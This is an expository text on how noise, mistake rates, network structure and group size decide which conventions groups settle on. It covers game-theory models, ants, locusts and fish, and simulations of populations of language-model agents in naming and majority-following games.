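A group of 100 stag hunters in which everyone meets everyone needs 25 mistakes in the same round to switch to hunting hare. At a mistake rate of 1%, that happens about once in 10²⁷ rounds. An observer would therefore see the group stay in the state it started in, and the stochastically stable state is irrelevant in practice. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, accepted this for large groups with uniform matching but found that it no longer holds when players interact only with a few neighbours.

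Suppose the 100 players are arranged in a circle and each meets only the two players next to them. If one player switches to hare by mistake, each neighbour now has one partner hunting stag and one hunting hare. Stag yields them 2 on average and hare yields 3, so they switch when they reconsider. The first player still has two stag-hunting neighbours and might switch back. But if the players who want to change do so one at a time in random order, one of the neighbours moves first two times out of three. There are then two adjacent hare hunters, neither gains by returning to stag, and hare hunting spreads around the circle. With 100 players each making independent mistakes 1% of the time, at least one errs in most rounds, so the change begins almost immediately.

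A cluster of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters shrinks, because the players at its edges have only one stag-hunting neighbour. The group needs at least 50 mistakes to leave the state in which everyone hunts hare. The stochastically stable state is the same as in the well-mixed group, but on the circle the group reaches it quickly, and the number of mistakes needed to reach it does not grow with the number of players.

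Experiments with people found differences in the same direction. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant outcome, while those arranged around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, also found less coordination on the payoff-dominant outcome around a circle, but the size of the neighbourhood made no difference in the long run. Neither result isolates the role of mistakes. People on a circle may also have been more cautious from the start because they could not influence everyone who affected them.

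For AI agents, the communication network matters as much as the mistake rate. In a test where every agent reads every message, a convention may survive any realistic number of mistakes. If the same agents were connected in a chain or circle, they might abandon it after a single error.

### When the mistake rate depends on the state

All these counts assume that mistakes are about equally likely in every state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) showed that if the mistake rate can vary freely from state to state, small rates can always be chosen that make the group spend nearly all its time at any one of the long-run outcomes possible without noise, or divide its time between them in any proportion.

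Suppose players in the stag hunt err with probability ε while the group is in the basin of hare hunting and with the smaller probability ε^α while it is in the basin of stag hunting. Leaving hare hunting still has a probability of order ε¹⁵, but leaving stag hunting now has a probability of order ε^(5α), which is smaller if α is greater than 3. Stag hunting then becomes stochastically stable, although its basin is narrower. Bergin and Lipman's example is a different coordination game, in which the critical exponent approaches 3/2 as the group grows.

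One proposed reason why mistake rates might differ between outcomes is that mistakes are really experiments. If so, players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, whereas players at the worse outcome may do so in the hope of reaching the better one.

Smaller differences in the rates do not have this effect. If the mistake rate in one state is a fixed multiple of the rate in another, even a tenth or a hundredth, the limit as mistakes become rare stays the same. When mistake rates are fixed, however, the limit is less useful than the rates themselves. If players err 1% of the time when hunting hare, stag hunting lasts longer than hare hunting only if players err less than about once in a million choices when hunting stag. If they err 10% of the time when hunting hare, the threshold is about once in a thousand.

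Local interaction also weakens the objection. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi based on how a risk-dominant action spreads between neighbours. On the circle, one mistake can still start the change to hare, even if that mistake is much rarer than before, while the number of mistakes needed to leave hare hunting grows with the size of the circle. With α = 4, for example, hare hunting is stochastically stable on any circle of ten or more players.

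### Mistakes that depend on payoffs

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, replied by modelling where mistakes come from. In their model, players can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, but care is costly and eliminating mistakes entirely is impossible. Players therefore take most care where a mistake would be most expensive. A player who mistakenly hunts stag among hare hunters gets 0 instead of 3, whereas one who mistakenly hunts hare among stag hunters gets 3 instead of 4. The loss is three times as large at universal hare hunting. With one cost function that van Damme and Weibull use, mistakes there become about a third as frequent when care is cheap. The basin of hare hunting is then both wider and deeper.

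Under certain conditions on the cost of care, all mistake rates fall at the same speed, and the earlier results hold. In an example that violates these conditions, the stochastically stable state may not be unique, but the risk-dominant state is still among the possible outcomes.

The disagreement is therefore about what agents respond to. Stag hunters earn more, so if contented players experiment less, stag hunting lasts longer than the simple count suggests. But stag hunters also lose less when they err, so if players err less often when an error would lose them more, hare hunting lasts longer. Finding out which applies to a given group of agents would require measuring the mistake rate separately in each convention.

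Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, analysed a more specific rule, called log-linear or logit response. A player who reconsiders chooses stag rather than hare with odds

P(stag)/P(hare) = exp(β × [payoff of stag − payoff of hare]).

A larger β means less noise. The formula is the same as the softmax for tokens, with payoffs in place of logits and β in place of 1/T. The rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models also has this form, with log-odds of 2β(x + h).

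Under logit response, a mistake is less likely the more payoff it gives up. The first stag hunter to switch gives up 1. The second gives up only 0.79, because one of the others already hunts hare, and the first five switches together give up 2.9. In the other direction, the first hare hunter to switch gives up 3, and the 15 switches needed give up 22.9 in total. The probability of each route is roughly exp(−β × total payoff loss), so logit response favours hare even more strongly than equal mistake rates do. If players reconsider one at a time, Blume's formula implies that the long-run time spent in universal stag hunting is exactly exp(−20β) times the time spent in universal hare hunting.

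Blume also showed that such results require the odds of choosing an action to depend only on the difference in payoffs, not on which action it is. If swapping the payoffs of stag and hare always swaps the probabilities of choosing them, the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable in a large group. Every rule without this symmetry selects the action that is not risk-dominant in at least one coordination game.

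Language models often lack this symmetry, because they prefer some names or digits regardless of any payoff. A fixed change in the odds would not matter in the limit of weak noise, but a preference built into a model's logits has more effect as the sampling temperature falls, just as a payoff does. Suppose agents choose by logit response but favor the word "stag" as if choosing it added b to their payoff. The factor exp(−20β) then becomes exp(−20β(1 − b)). If b is greater than 1, stag hunting becomes stochastically stable, even though the actual payoffs are unchanged.

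### When agents make the same mistake together

The probability of five independent mistakes is very low because it is the product of five small numbers. A failure that affects every agent at once, such as a faulty tool or a misleading message, needs to happen only once.

Suppose the 20 players still err independently 1% of the time, but a shared failure also makes all of them take the opposite of their usual action once in a million rounds. Stag hunting then ends about once in 420,000 rounds instead of once in 730,000, and hare hunting ends once in a million rounds instead of once in 7 × 10²⁵. The share of time spent hunting stag rises from almost zero to about 30%. An engineer who measured only how often individual agents err would hardly notice the additional mistakes.

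The effect of the shared failure depends on which option it sends the agents to. If it always sends them to hare, for instance because they lose contact and fall back on the safe option, it only shortens the time they spend hunting stag. If it always sends them to stag, it only interrupts hare hunting, and the share of time they spend hunting stag rises to about 42%.

A shock can move the group to another stable state without making every agent err. Suppose the mistake rate is 1% in ordinary rounds but rises to 50% for everyone in one round out of a million. Within such a round the agents still err independently, and 15 or more of them err about 2% of the time, so these shocks end hare hunting about once in 50 million rounds.

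Shared noise also limits how much a larger group can delay escape. In the double well, if the only noise is independent and contributes 2.5/N to D, doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents raises the mean escape time from 660 to 98,000, and the time continues to grow exponentially with N. If shared noise adds a constant 0.025 to D, the mean escape time stays below 98,000 for any N.

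## How the strength of noise changes which states exist

When random shocks carry a group from one convention to another, both conventions are attractors of the noise-free system, and the noise affects only how long the group stays at each. Noise can also create states that the noise-free system lacks. In a noise-induced transition, the states a system usually occupies change because the noise changes, while the average forces stay the same. Horsthemke and Lefever developed the general theory of these transitions. In the cases below, they happen because the strength of the noise depends on the system's state.

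### Where a noisy group spends its time

The stationary density P(x) shows how a group divides its time among the possible states over a very long run. Its peaks are the most probable states. To find them for the noisy equation dx = f(x) dt + σ g(x) dW, one balances two flows. The drift carries runs past the state x at rate fP, and the noise spreads them towards states where σ²g²P is smaller. Once the density has stopped changing, the flows cancel:

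fP = d/dx(½σ²g²P).

At a peak the slope of P is zero, which leaves

f = σ² g g′,

where g′ is the slope of g. Artime, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Herding and idiosyncratic choices*, use an equivalent condition for groups that choose between two options.

If the kicks have the same strength everywhere, g′ is zero and the peaks lie where f = 0, at the attractors of the noise-free system. If the strength varies, the peaks shift towards states where the kicks are weaker, because the group leaves those states more slowly. With no drift, P is proportional to 1/g², so the group spends four times as long in a region where the kicks are half as strong.

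The condition uses the Itô convention, in which the state just before a kick sets the kick's strength, so the kicks average to zero. Under the Stratonovich convention, the other common choice, they do not, and the condition becomes f = ½σ²gg′. *Intrinsic noise-induced phase transitions* argues that the Itô convention should be expected when the noise originates inside the system. The Itô convention suits a group of agents because the chance of each switch depends on how many agents hold each option before the switch.

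### Kirman's ants

*Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) examines why ants with two identical food sources concentrate on one and later switch to the other. People choosing between restaurants do the same. Kirman explained this behavior with a simple model of recruitment, which physicists call the noisy voter model. At least four fields arrived at the model independently, according to *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (Carro, Toral and San Miguel, 2016).

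Kirman's model is the earlier convention model without majority-following. Each of N agents switches between options A and B spontaneously at rate a and copies a randomly chosen agent at rate h. If n agents use A, another joins them at rate (N − n)(a + hn/N), and one leaves at rate n(a + h(N − n)/N). Each event changes the lead x by 2/N. The average change and the variance per unit of time are therefore

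f(x) = −2ax  and  σ²g(x)² = [4a + 2h(1 − x²)]/N.

As before, copying adds noise but no average push, and the kicks are strongest at the even split.

For this model σ²gg′ is −2hx/N, so the condition for a peak becomes −2ax = −2hx/N. Unless a happens to equal h/N, only the even split, x = 0, satisfies it. If a is above h/N, the pull towards the even split outweighs the effect of the noise and the density has its peak there. If a is below h/N, the even split is the least probable state, and the density rises all the way to full agreement on either side. When a is much smaller than h, the density is close to

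P(x) ∝ (1 − x²)^(aN/h − 1),

or [s(1 − s)]^(aN/h − 1) in terms of the share s of agents using A.

With a = 0.01 and h = 1, the threshold is at N = 100. The event rates give the exact long-run shares of time:

| Agents | At least 90% use the same option | Between 40% and 60% use A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 8% |
| 50 | 44% | 14% |
| 100 | 22% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 47% |

With 100 agents, the number choosing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Smaller groups alternate between near-agreement on A and near-agreement on B, and larger ones stay close to an even split, even though individual agents behave the same way in groups of every size.

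The average equation, dx/dt = −2ax, is also the same in every row, and its only resting state is the even split. At full agreement, the drift points back towards the middle. *Analysis of stochastic bifurcations with phase portraits* (2018) notes that a density can nevertheless peak at such a boundary, and that this peak has no counterpart in a deterministic description.

The average equation correctly predicts the lead averaged over many runs. If all agents start on A, this average is 0.37 after 50 time units, whatever the size of the group. With 10,000 agents, nearly every run has a lead between 0.2 and 0.5 at that time. With 20 agents, some runs are still close to agreement on A and others have moved towards B, so few have a lead near the average.

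Kirman drew a related conclusion about herding in financial markets. Traders can swing from all being optimistic one month to all being pessimistic the next without switching equilibria, if "equilibrium" means a stable distribution over states rather than a single state.

"More noise" is ambiguous in this model. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, point out that "noisy" in the model's name refers only to spontaneous switching, although copying is random too. More spontaneous switching moves the group towards an even split, while the random fluctuations from copying, which are larger in smaller groups, move it towards agreement. Their simulations of 500 agents with a copying rate of 1 illustrate the effect of spontaneous switching, for which the threshold rate is a = 1/500. At a = 1/2,000 the group switched between near-agreement on either side, and at a = 1/50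 it stayed around an even split.

### How long agreement lasts

For small groups, Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, derived a mean time from full agreement on one option to full agreement on the other of approximately

1/a + 2N/h.

The first term reflects how often successful takeovers begin. When all N agents agree, spontaneous switches produce dissenters at a total rate of aN. Copying favours neither option, so a single dissenter's option has about a 1 in N chance of taking over the group. The two factors of N cancel, so successful takeovers begin at rate a. With a = 0.01 and h = 1, the mean time is about 120 for a group of 10 and 140 for a group of 20.

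Agreement behaves very differently when it is maintained by a barrier between two attractors. In the double-well example, doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents made escape take about 150 times as long. Measuring switching times at several group sizes can therefore help show which mechanism maintains a group's agreement. Biancalani and colleagues proposed this as an experiment because the rates a and h are hard to measure directly. Under copying, the switching times of small groups should increase linearly with N, with intercept 1/a and slope 2/h. The alternation should disappear above a group size of h/a.

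Real surroundings can change when switches happen. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) adds a food source that shrinks as the colony feeds there. The longer the colony stays, the more likely it is to leave, so a second switch soon after the first is unlikely. An observer who knows when the last switch occurred can therefore forecast the next one better than in Kirman's model.

### Evidence from ants, locusts and fish

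One-sided foraging is well documented in ants, but its cause is less certain. *The trail less traveled* says that several species show it and that it may be an unavoidable by-product of recruitment by scent trails. *Noise and Function* (2016) describes Y-maze experiments in which a minority of ants strayed from the trail into the other branch. In its mathematical model, how often individual ants make errors determines how often the colony switches. Too many errors make a colony abandon good food, while too few keep it at one source after a better one has appeared. This evidence doesn't establish that noise creates the one-sided states, because a colony with two real attractors would also concentrate on one source and occasionally switch. Biancalani and colleagues presented their account as a hypothesis to test.

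For locusts and fish, researchers have estimated the drift and the noise from recordings. They collect all the moments when the group was in a given state and measure how that state changed shortly afterwards. The average change gives the drift, and the average squared change gives the strength of the noise.

In *United by noise*, Yates, Erban and colleagues (2009) applied it to groups of 5 to 100 young locusts marching for eight hours in a ring-shaped arena. Smaller groups marched one way for up to two or three hours and then reversed within minutes. Crowded groups kept one direction throughout. The analysis left out the first two hours, when activity was still changing, and groups of more than 40, which reversed too rarely. In groups of 30, the noise was strongest when equal numbers marched each way, as in Kirman's model. But the drift had the shape of a double well, pushing the group away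 from the even split and towards marching together. The mean time between reversals also grew roughly exponentially with group size. Both findings indicate that the locusts' order does not depend on noise alone.

Yates and colleagues inferred that individual locusts move more randomly when the group loses its alignment. In their original simulation, each locust's noise was constant and the group's was roughly constant too. When they made each simulated locust move more randomly at low alignment, the group's noise varied with alignment as observed in real locusts, and the group reversed direction less often. This is one possible explanation, but Jhawar and Guttal show that group noise can peak when a group is evenly split even if no individual changes its behaviour, as happens when individuals simply copy one another.

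Fish gave the opposite result. In *Noise-Induced Schooling of Fish*, Jhawar, Morris and colleagues (2019) filmed groups of 15, 30 and 60 young cichlids in a shallow tank 180 cm across, for about three and a half hours per group size. They averaged the fishes' directions into an arrow whose length is 1 if all the fish swim the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. The most frequent arrows had a length close to 1 with 15 fish and close to 0 with 60, while groups of 30 showed some of both.

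The drift was a weak pull towards disorder in all three group sizes, and the noise was strongest in the disordered state. The fitted equation has the same form as Kirman's, with a = 0.05 and h = 2 per second. Its threshold, h/a, is 40 fish, which is between the sizes of the groups that were mostly aligned and those whose most frequent state was disorder.

The researchers then simulated different rules for individual fish, including averaging the directions of neighbours and interactions among up to five fish at once. Simulated fish that copied one other fish at a time gave the best match, although weak interactions among three or more could also be present. Excluding frames with a fish within 15 cm of the wall hardly changed the fitted equation. In groups of 120 and 240, the most frequent state moved further towards disorder. The main analysis excluded these groups because fish in different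 parts of the tank sometimes swam in different directions, so a single arrow no longer described the whole group well.

Where the fish data peak also depends on the quantity plotted. The arrow has two components, and groups of 60 fish are most often near the point where both are zero. In a plot of only the arrow's length, even these groups appear mostly ordered, because many arrows share a large length and very few have a length near zero. Any claim about a group's "most probable state" therefore has to specify the variable.

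### Large groups and uneven networks

The threshold a = h/N approaches zero as the group grows. With h = 1, a group of 10,000 favours agreement only if each agent switches spontaneously less than once for every 10,000 times it copies someone. In an infinite group, any spontaneous switching leads to an even split. *Stochastic Effects in Physical Systems* gives another reason not to call such a change a true phase transition: the system keeps jumping between the two peaks and never settles at one.

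The calculation so far assumes that everyone can copy everyone. If agents copy only their contacts in a network, Carro and colleagues put the threshold at approximately

a = (h/N)(1 + v/k²),

where k is the average number of contacts and v is the variance of that number between agents. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the result is h/N as before. In an uneven network, the well-connected agents influence many others, so the group fluctuates like a smaller one. For example, if the standard deviation of the number of contacts equals the mean, 2,000 agents have the threshold of 1,000.

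Carro and colleagues tested this with simulations of 2,500 agents who had eight contacts on average. The threshold was almost three times as high in a network where each agent had either 4 or 50 contacts as in one with randomly placed links, although the formula somewhat overstated the effect. A few widely copied agents can therefore keep a group near agreement at sizes where a well-mixed group would divide evenly.

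### Copying one agent or following a majority

A small change to the copying rule makes agreement survive in large groups. Suppose an agent looks at two randomly chosen agents instead of one, and switches only if both disagree with it. The average equation becomes

dx/dt = −2ax + (h/2)·x(1 − x²).

This is the equation for majority-following in groups of three, with h in place of r₃. The even split is now unstable whenever a is below h/4, regardless of N. With a = 0.01 and h = 1, a group of 10,000 agents that each copy one other agent stays near an even split. If each agent looks at two others instead, the group settles with about 99% on one option.

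Artime and colleagues analysed the general rule, in which an agent switches only if q randomly chosen agents all disagree with it. In a large group the even split is unstable if

a/h < (q − 1)/2^q.

The right-hand side is 0 for q = 1 and 1/4 for q = 2. As a rises under simple copying (q = 1), the most probable state jumps from full agreement to an even split at the threshold. With q = 2, the majority shrinks gradually, from 99% of the group at a/h = 0.01 to about 72% at a/h = 0.2, and the group is evenly split at 0.25. If q is above 5, the even split and both majorities are all stable over a range of noise levels. For q = 6, this range is between a/h = 0.078 and 0.089, according to the approximate formulas. Within the range, the state a large group occupies depends on where it started.

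In a small group, random fluctuations therefore create agreement under simple copying but disturb it under majority-following, where the agents' average behavior already produces agreement. A test with 20 agents may not reveal this difference, because both rules can produce near-agreement with occasional reversals. A test with several hundred agents would, because agreement should last longer under majority-following and disappear under copying. Experiments that vary both group size and sampling temperature provide estimates of where language models fall between the two rules.

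Memory can also preserve agreement in large groups. Artime and colleagues let agents copy one other agent at a time but made them less likely to do so the longer they had held their current option. An agent that had kept its option for τ updates considered copying with probability 1/(τ + 2). The group then favoured one option as long as fewer than about 7.6% of updates were random choices, and this threshold did not fall as the group grew.

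In groups with more than two possible patterns, rising noise can add and remove states several times. Dossetti, Sevilla and Kenkre (2008), in *Phase transitions induced by complex nonlinear noise*, simulated 200 moving agents. Each agent steered towards the average direction of itself and its four nearest neighbours, with a random error up to a maximum angle. The swarm can either travel together in one direction or circle a slowly drifting centre.

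| Maximum error | What the swarm does |
|---|---|
| Below about 79° | Travels or circles, depending on how it started |
| 79° to 97° | Always ends up travelling |
| 97° to 107° | Switches back and forth between travelling and circling |
| Above 107° | Always ends up circling |

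## Group size and sampling temperature in populations of language models

Agreement can last in a group of any size if its members follow the majority, but only in a small group if members copy one randomly chosen agent at a time. To find out which rule language models resemble, researchers have measured how a model responds to other agents' choices and then simulated groups of different sizes. The effect of size depends on what each agent sees. Larger groups are more predictable when agents meet in pairs and remember a few recent partners, but many models stop reaching full agreement when each agent reads a long list of everyone's current choices.

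### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a group without a leader agrees on a name for something. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and sends it to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. The number of words rises at first as agents invent them. Then the lists begin to overlap, and eventually one word replaces all the others.

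Flint and colleagues had language models play a version with two words and no separate speaker. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ, and each then sees the other's choice. Each agent's prompt contains these rules, a record of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a wider group, and agents are rewarded only for agreeing with their current partner.

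Calling a model for every meeting would be too slow for groups of thousands, so Flint and colleagues computed the word probabilities in advance. This was possible because an agent's choice depends only on its memory, and there are just 1,365 possible memories of zero to five meetings. They turned each memory into a prompt, recorded the logits of the two words at the point where the answer appears, and converted them into probabilities using softmax at a temperature of 0.5. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and draws a word. The simulations closely matched test runs that called the models directly.

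The study covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), with eleven word pairs chosen because models are prone to bias on them. All agents in a group used the same model. For very large groups, the mean-field equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The negative term counts agents whose memory k is replaced by a newer one, and the sum counts agents who end up with memory k. The two terms balance when every agent's memory contains only the same one word and every agent repeats it, so full agreement on either word is a steady state.

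### Larger groups and more certain outcomes

For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", larger groups ended with "African" in a larger share of runs. The last column shows run-to-run consistency, calculated with the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for single agents.

| Agents | Share of runs ending with "African", p | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 0.19 |
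| 100 | 98.1% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |

The 2025 preprint by Flint and colleagues gave 62.6% for three agents and the same figures for the other sizes. A single GPT-4o agent with an empty memory chooses each word about half the time, so the preference for "African" comes entirely from how agents respond to their meetings.

In a small group, whichever word happens to come up a few times early on fills most memories within a few rounds. In a large group, these chance differences cancel out, and the agents' average response determines which word wins. The mean-field equation has only one path from empty memories, which ends at one word. For most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the losing word was unstable, or both agreements were stable and the starting point lay in the winning word's basin of attraction. In the second case, a large group that started out using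 the losing word would keep it, so the claim that a large group always ends at the same word refers to groups that start without memories.

The outcome became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In an experiment with 100 agents, the outcome would therefore be certain for one model and uncertain for another, and neither result would generalize to other sizes.

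The outcome that becomes certain in larger groups can also be the opposite of what single agents prefer. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". An agent's preference with an empty memory is one of 1,365 probabilities and affects only its first choice. The other probabilities determine how readily agents abandon each word after a mismatch. If agents give up "straight" more readily than "gay", the group drifts towards "gay", and a larger group gives this drift more time to act before chance produces agreement. With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Forecasts based on single agents can therefore get worse as the group grows, even though the outcome becomes easier to predict from trials with groups of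 the same size.

Groups do not always agree on one word. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" kept using both, because agreement on either word is unstable in the mean-field equation. When agents added short justifications to their choices instead of exchanging only the chosen words, the collective preference still strengthened with group size, though Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

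### Following a visible majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent the choices of the whole group. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supports, and then states which option it supports. Agents have no memory and earn no reward. The options are the letters k and z, which the program swaps at random between steps so that a model's bias toward one letter cannot favour either side.

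If m is the lead of the first option, the probability that an agent chooses that option is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

β, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they always join the larger side. The curve fitted every model tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which slightly favored the minority when the majority was small.

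An agent's new choice counts as +1 or −1, with an average of 2P − 1 = tanh(βm). If each agent updates once per unit of time, the lead in a very large group changes at the speed

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

Near the even split, tanh(βm) is about βm, so the speed is about (β − 1)m. A small lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. Agents that each copied one randomly chosen agent would have P = ½(1 + m), which has the same slope at the even split as the curve for β = 1. Most of the tested models had a β above 1 in small groups, so they followed the majority strongly enough for a small lead to grow in a large group with the same β. With β = 1.5, for example, a large group ends with about 93% of agents on one option.

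Full agreement requires a larger β. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β is above ½ ln N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above this threshold, the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, all the dissenters must return to the majority at once, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in none.

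For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the two meet. It is about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had larger critical sizes.

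A group just past its critical size is still largely ordered. For Llama 3 at 30 agents, β is about 1.7, and the equation for dm/dt predicts a majority of 96%, or one or two dissenters. They would have little effect on a majority vote, but a task that requires every agent to use the same protocol might fail.

The program removes any preference between the letters, so each wins half of the runs at every group size. A larger group therefore does not make the winner easier to forecast here.

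### Why a longer list weakens the majority's pull

If β did not depend on group size, a model with β above 1 would keep a majority in a group of any size. To find out why β falls as groups grow, Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave six models the original prompt with lists of agents of different lengths. When three quarters of the agents supported one option, the models followed the majority at every length. Small majorities became harder for some models to follow as the list got longer. β declined with list length for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but stayed near 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even the smallest majorities at every length.

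Itkin then added the number of supporters of each option to the prompt, and GPT-4o's β no longer declined. This suggests that β had declined because the model had to work out the counts from the list, but the added sentence also made the prompt longer and drew attention to the numbers. As a control, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, and its accuracy did not fall as the list grew longer.

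Itkin interprets these results as a limit on perception, but in the control GPT-4o evidently could find the majority in a long list when asked to. De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in performance on simple counting tasks and linked the fall in β to the social setting of the prompt. Both sets of results fit a narrower explanation, that GPT-4o counts less accurately when asked which option to support. Under either explanation, the critical group size depends on how the agents receive their information, and an engineer could probably raise it by giving the agents a tally.

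The two studies' critical sizes are not comparable because they use different definitions. Itkin places the limit at the size where β falls to 1 and any majority disappears, which gives about 900 agents for GPT-4o instead of 80. By that definition, DeepSeek has no limit. But with β = 1.9, DeepSeek groups larger than about 45 agents would no longer reach full agreement quickly, because ½ ln 45 is 1.9. A very large DeepSeek group would have a stable majority of about 97%. Itkin also cautions that the method overestimates β in small groups.

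The role of the list also explains why group size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. An agent in the naming game reads at most five past meetings whatever the group's size, so its individual randomness stays the same and averages out as the group grows. An agent that reads the whole group's choices gets a longer prompt in a larger group, which can make its own choices more random.

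### Groups that hold an opinion their members disfavour

Unlike the letters k and z, real options often have meanings, and models lean towards some of them. De Marzo and colleagues therefore replace m with m + h in the curve from their study of conformity, where h is the model's leaning. They estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", again by showing each agent everyone else's opinion.

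A group can stay at the opinion it disfavours if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2, the right-hand side is 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly split group picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time, and a large group that starts evenly split ends with 99% in favour. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the disfavoured opinion, the group settles with 94% holding it. If h were 0.3, this second attractor would not exist, and the group would settle on the favoured opinion from any starting split.

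More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favoured one.

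The paper calls such groups misaligned, meaning only that their opinion goes against the models' own leaning. A misaligned group could also stay at a correct answer that its members would reject if the others were evenly split. The result concerns stability, and it means that testing a model alone shows its leaning but not the opinion a group will hold.

Temporary pressure can move a group between the two states. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them. The group kept the opinion that the added agents had imposed. For another pair, "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", the leaning was too strong for a second attractor, and the group returned to its original opinion after the added agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

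The number of stubborn agents needed depends heavily on which way they push the group. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the paper's equations imply that moving a group of 50 away from its favoured opinion needs about 20 stubborn agents, while bringing it back needs only about two. In some of the fitted cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a few stubborn agents that post often could have the effect of many.

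### Temperature and the randomness of choices

De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial change in the curve when they raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in the three models they tested. If the logits depended only on m, the log-odds 2βm would be inversely proportional to the temperature, and this increase would have added noise to the group by cutting β to a fifth. In their study of conformity, they also found no substantial change between 0.1 and 0.5. Flint and colleagues report that their results hold at other temperatures too.

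A likely reason is that much of the randomness enters before sampling. Every prompt contains new random names, and a model may give nearly the same answer to a particular prompt at any of these temperatures but different answers to different prompts. In that case, β reflects how much the model's answer varies with irrelevant details of the prompt, and lowering the temperature would not make the group more orderly.

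Temperature does matter in other versions of the game. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used the original rules, with a speaker, a listener and lists of words, but changed one step. The program shows the listener's list to a model and asks whether to add the speaker's word, instead of checking whether the word is on the list. If the model answers yes, both agents delete all their other words. If it answers no, the listener adds the word.

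The model can make two kinds of error. It can answer no when the word is on the list (a missed agreement) or yes when it is not (a false agreement). If π is the probability of a yes when the word is on the list and φ the probability of a yes when it is not, the original game has π = 1 and φ = 0. The question's wording may have influenced both rates, since it is about adding a word, while a yes removes all the other words. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other phrasings.

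They ran groups of up to 150 agents at eleven temperatures between 0.05 and 2 and found three types of listener:

- Llama 3.1 8B is permissive. As the temperature rose from 0.05 to 2, π fell from about 1 to 0.55, and φ reached about 0.5 early in the run. Agreement took about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest.
- Mistral 7B hardly responds to temperature. It recognised words on the list almost without fail, made few false agreements and took about equally long at every temperature.
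- Phi-3 14B is conservative. It rarely made false agreements, but π was only 0.75 at the lowest temperature and 0.30 at the highest.

Higher temperatures also made group size matter more for Llama. The time a group of N agents took to agree grew roughly as N^1.3 at low temperatures and N² at a temperature of 2, so doubling the group multiplied the time by about 2.5 and 4, respectively. The groups ranged only from 50 to 150 agents, which is too narrow a range to show how groups far larger than that would behave.

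In groups of 150, Phi-3 settled faster at higher temperatures, even though it missed more agreements. At a temperature of 2, agents soon had about one word each, but at 0.05 they accumulated more than 30 on average, and these long lists took longer to clear. Low-temperature sampling may also slow settling, because a model that rejects a particular word and list will nearly always reject them again. At a high temperature, another attempt may succeed. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that rare false agreements also help break deadlocks when few words remain.

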